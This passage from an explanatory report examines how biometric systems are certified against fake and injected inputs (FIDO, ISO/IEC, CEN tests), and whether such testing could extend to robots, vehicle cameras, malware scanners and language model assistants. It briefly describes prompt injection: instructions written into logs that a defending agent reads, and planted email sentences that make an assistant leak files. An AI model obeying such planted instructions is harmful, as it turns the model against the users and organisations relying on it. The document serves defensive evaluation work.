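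Mayoral-Vilches proposes that manufacturers enrol products in continuous testing by a defensive AI agent, which would keep attacking the product with current methods and help repair the flaws it finds. Authorities would judge products against a regularly updated description of attackers' abilities, and a major change in those abilities could reopen an assessment. In his tests on two robots, such a defender cut the share of goals that an attacking agent achieved, from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. These figures need independent confirmation because they come from controlled evaluations by his company, Alias Robotics, which makes the tools he relies on.

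He concedes that people would have to supervise the defender, that continuous defence costs money, and that the defender could itself be attacked. The last point is especially awkward for manipulated inputs, because if the defending agent uses a language model to read logs and network traffic, an attacker can write instructions into them.

There are also legal difficulties. A product could lose its conformity overnight because someone published a new attack technique, when a shop might have thousands of units in stock. Somebody would have to decide which techniques count and how long manufacturers have to respond. Testing an assistant daily would produce a new attack success rate each time, but neither the AI Act nor the CRA sets a maximum acceptable rate.

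## How are biometric systems certified against fake inputs?

Biometric systems recognise people by their face, fingerprint, eyes or voice, for example to unlock a phone or open a bank account remotely. Laboratories already attack these AI systems with fake inputs and use the results to decide whether a product passes.

An attacker can get a fake face into a facial recognition system in two ways. In a **presentation attack**, the attacker shows the sensor something fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video playing on a phone. In an **injection attack**, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the software behind it, as the fraudsters in Shanghai did with their doctored phone. Tests for presentation attacks are older and more settled than tests for injection attacks.

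### Testing with 210 fakes

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually known as 30107-3, describes how to test products against presentation attacks and report the results. Certification programmes that use these methods set their own pass marks. The FIDO Alliance, an association of technology and security companies, runs two such programmes, one for components such as a phone's fingerprint reader and one for face checks that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

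FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they need and by how hard it is to get the victim's features. For faces, the levels look like this:

| Level | Time | Skill | Examples | Types tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Up to a day | Layperson | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen, video made from one photo with a cheap deepfake tool | 6 |
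| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Paper mask, video of the victim, video made from several images with a cheap deepfake tool | 8 |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, video made with a more sophisticated deepfake tool | None |

A "type" here means fakes made by the same method from different people's features. Photos of 15 people printed on one printer model are a single type, and photos printed on another model are a second type.

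The test then goes as follows.

1. The laboratory enrols 15 people in the system.
2. It makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all, and checks their quality. It might, for instance, try them on a similar system that has no defence against fakes. Without this check, a product could pass because the laboratory's masks were badly made.
3. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries per type and 2,100 overall. A try ends when the product accepts or rejects the fake, or gives up.
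4. For each type, it calculates the share of tries in which the product accepted the fake.

The component programme allows up to 15% of tries with each type of fake to succeed at its lower levels and 7% at its higher ones, or at most 22 and 10 successes in 150 tries. Face checks for identity documents must stay within 7% for each type and 4% across all types. A face check that accepted ten fakes of every type would meet the first limit but fail the second, with 140 successes when the maximum is 84.

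### Why the worst type decides

Suppose a laboratory tries three types of fake on a face check. Printed photos succeed 0% of the time, paper masks 2% and videos 20%. With 150 tries each, that makes 33 successes in 450, an average of 7.3%. But an attacker who discovers the weakness will use a video every time and succeed on one try in five. FIDO therefore applies its limit to each type separately and has the laboratory report the rate for the most successful one. Here that rate is 20%, so the product fails even the 15% limit despite its 7.3% average.

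ISO/IEC give an example with ten types of fake. One system always detects nine of the types but never the tenth, so it detects 90% of all attacks. Another detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average but is less secure, since anyone who learns about the tenth type can always get in. If something else prevented attackers from using that type, the first system would be better.

### Genuine users

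A product could stop every fake by rejecting everybody, so the laboratory also measures how often it refuses genuine users. Each participant makes ten tries, with changes in lighting, pose and expression for a face check. FIDO requires a refusal rate below 5% or 7%, depending on the programme and level. The vendor chooses how strict the product is, but the laboratory keeps that setting fixed throughout, so the vendor can't use a strict setting against masks and a lenient one for genuine users.

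The result also depends on who counts as a normal user. The Czech edition of the ISO/IEC standard, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), gives the example of a vendor that defines correct use of a fingerprint reader as use with clean fingers. A tester could exclude everyone whose fingers aren't perfectly clean, but a deployed system has to work for those people too.

Product descriptions often quote another figure, the false accept rate, which can be as low as 1 in 10,000. It measures how often the product mistakes one person for another when the impostor shows their own face or finger. FIDO warns that this rate gives no information about deliberate attacks.

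### How strict is 7%?

FIDO lets a certified face check allow at most five tries. If the tries were independent, a type of fake that succeeds 7% of the time would get an attacker in within five tries about 30% of the time. Without a limit on tries, meeting the pass mark would give little protection.

The true rate may also be higher than the measured one. If a type of attack succeeds in 10 of 150 tries, the product passes, but the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 11%. FIDO applies its limit for attacks to the measured rate, whereas for refusals of genuine users it uses the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. It expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck.

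Other testers set different requirements. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), by the testing laboratory iBeta, describes the laboratory's own Level 2 test, which used five types of attack with up to $300 of materials for each and allowed only 1% of the attacks to succeed. Typical attacks included silicone and latex masks, which FIDO doesn't test because it puts them in Level C. A buyer who hears that a face check "passed testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3" still has to ask which attacks the laboratory used and how many it allowed to succeed.

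No theory determines what the limit should be, and FIDO has changed its own several times. Under a draft from January 2018, a product could pass even if one type of fake succeeded almost half the time. FIDO tightened the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the easier 15% level a year later.

### Injection attacks

The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the sensor, so a product can pass without anyone testing it against injected video. FIDO's face check programme also covers injection, but the laboratory only confirms that the vendor's documentation of its protections meets the requirement. FIDO says that future versions may include penetration testing.

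An injection attack needs a delivery method and content to deliver. The method might be an altered app or a virtual camera, which is a program that other software recognises as a webcam. The content might be a recording of the victim or a generated face. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories says that products need defences against both the method and the content. Software that detects generated faces, for example, may miss a stolen recording of a real one. Allgrove adds that injection attacks are probably harder to start with than presentation attacks but can be carried out on a much larger scale. An attacker can reuse a virtual camera to send many different faces, but would need a new mask for each victim.

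The European standards body CEN published a test method, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. It requires a test with genuine users but leaves out presentation attacks, so a vendor needs a separate test for those. Laboratories rate each injection attack by factors such as the time and expertise it takes, much as Common Criteria evaluators rate attack potential. iBeta's staff describe the two upper levels in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). "Substantial" includes virtual webcams and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. For "High", the laboratory also alters the phone's operating system to replace the camera's video.

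The vendor Aware passed a test in May 2026 in which none of 600 injection attacks succeeded and none of 300 genuine attempts were refused, according to Biometric Update's *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*. Innovatrics reached the High level with no successful attacks but refused 1.3% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

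I'd be cautious about test results that report zero successful attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, 600 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.5%. If a laboratory spread them evenly over ten attack types, each type would get 60 tries, and the bound for each would be 5%. Vendors also have little reason to announce a failed test, so we can't tell from public results how hard the test is to pass.

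The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still unfinished in 2026. A joint group of biometrics and cybersecurity experts is developing it from the CEN text and circulated a first working draft in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). iBeta's staff spoke of publication in 2027, while Allgrove expected the standard to take almost two more years to mature. NVLAP, the US accreditation programme for laboratories, considers the CEN method outside its scope.

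The vendor Veridas says that European rules on remote identity checks already make the CEN test mandatory, and that banks need a compliant process by 10 July 2027, when new anti-money-laundering rules apply. According to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*, Veridas had just obtained a certificate when it said this, so it has an interest in the deadline.

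### Why these tests are possible

A face check has the narrow task of deciding whether the right live person is in front of the camera. The laboratory knows the correct answer for every attempt, so nobody has to judge whether an attack partly succeeded.

Presentation attacks are also physical. Someone has to make each mask and hold it up to the camera, so an attacker can't easily try a million variations. A test of 2,100 tries therefore imitates real attackers better than it would for software that they can attack automatically. Injection attacks don't have this physical limit, which is one reason to trust the zeros less.

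The laboratory also works from a list of attack types with a pass mark for each. FIDO's secretariat checks that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes, because otherwise vendors could choose the laboratory with the least convincing masks.

### What the tests miss

The main weakness of testing biometric systems against a list of fakes is that, as ISO/IEC warn, error rates for one set of fakes can't be assumed to apply to another. Fingerprint fakes alone vary in material, moisture, age and temperature, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of types. Testing them all properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations to the sensor, and the results still wouldn't carry over to a new material.

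FIDO partly compensates by requiring the laboratory to tailor four of the eight Level B types to the product's technology. But the laboratory also has to give the vendor the recipes for all the fakes well before the test, which is notice a criminal wouldn't give. The vendor can therefore adapt to the attacks, whereas in the experiments on language models by Nasr and colleagues the attacker could adapt to the defence.

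FIDO's attack levels go out of date as tools for generating faces get cheaper, because attacks that once needed an expert become possible for a layperson. In 2023, FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B but left the more sophisticated ones in Level C, which it doesn't test. It expects to move attacks between levels as they become easier, but a product certified under the old list won't have been tested against attacks later moved out of Level C.

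It's hard to find out how often tested products are later defeated. The Shanghai fraud shows that a face check can fail in use, but it doesn't show how a laboratory-tested one would have performed. Outsiders can't easily check the test reports, because FIDO lets only the vendor share the full report. Other kinds of certified products have failed, such as the PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip, so there is no reason to think certified biometric products are immune.

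### Which conditions carry over to other AI systems?

| System | Task | How the input arrives | Counterpart to refusing a genuine user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera that reads road signs | Narrow | Usually a physical sign | Misreading an unaltered sign |
| Malware scanner | Narrow | A file | Blocking a harmless program |
| Language model assistant | Often open-ended | Text | Failing an ordinary task |

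Vehicle cameras are the closest match. A laboratory could put tape, stickers and paint on a set of signs, drive past each several times at fixed speeds and in different light, and report the misreading rate for each type of alteration. McAfee's strip of tape would be a cheap Level A attack. The pass mark would have to depend on what the car does with the reading, because showing a wrong number on the dashboard is less dangerous than accelerating in response to it. There is also no equivalent of a five-try limit, because one altered sign can affect every car that passes.

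**Malware scanners**, like biometric systems, have a narrow task. Testers could list known ways of disguising a malicious file, report a detection rate for each, and run the disguised files to check that they still do harm. But an attacker can buy the scanner and test thousands of files on it in private. Once one gets through, it will probably get past every other copy of the same version, so a low success rate per attempt protects a scanner much less than it protects a face check. The list would also have missed the Cylance bypass until Skylight discovered it. After that, a separate detection rate for that type of disguise would have exposed the problem immediately.

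Language model assistants fit this kind of certification worst, because attacks that look like one type can behave very differently. Ye and colleagues found that a command to leak a file can work rarely or usually depending on the text around it, and a single rate for all such commands would hide that difference. FIDO's 7% would also be far too high for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker could get around a limit of five tries per sender by opening new accounts.

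Some of the biometric testing method still applies to the insurer's assistant. A tester can report the result for the worst type of attack, as Damianakis and Psounis propose, and measure performance on ordinary tasks at the same settings used for the attacks. The insurer could also limit its assistant to filling in fixed fields. A laboratory would then know the right answer for every test email and could count how often a planted sentence changed the assistant's answer.
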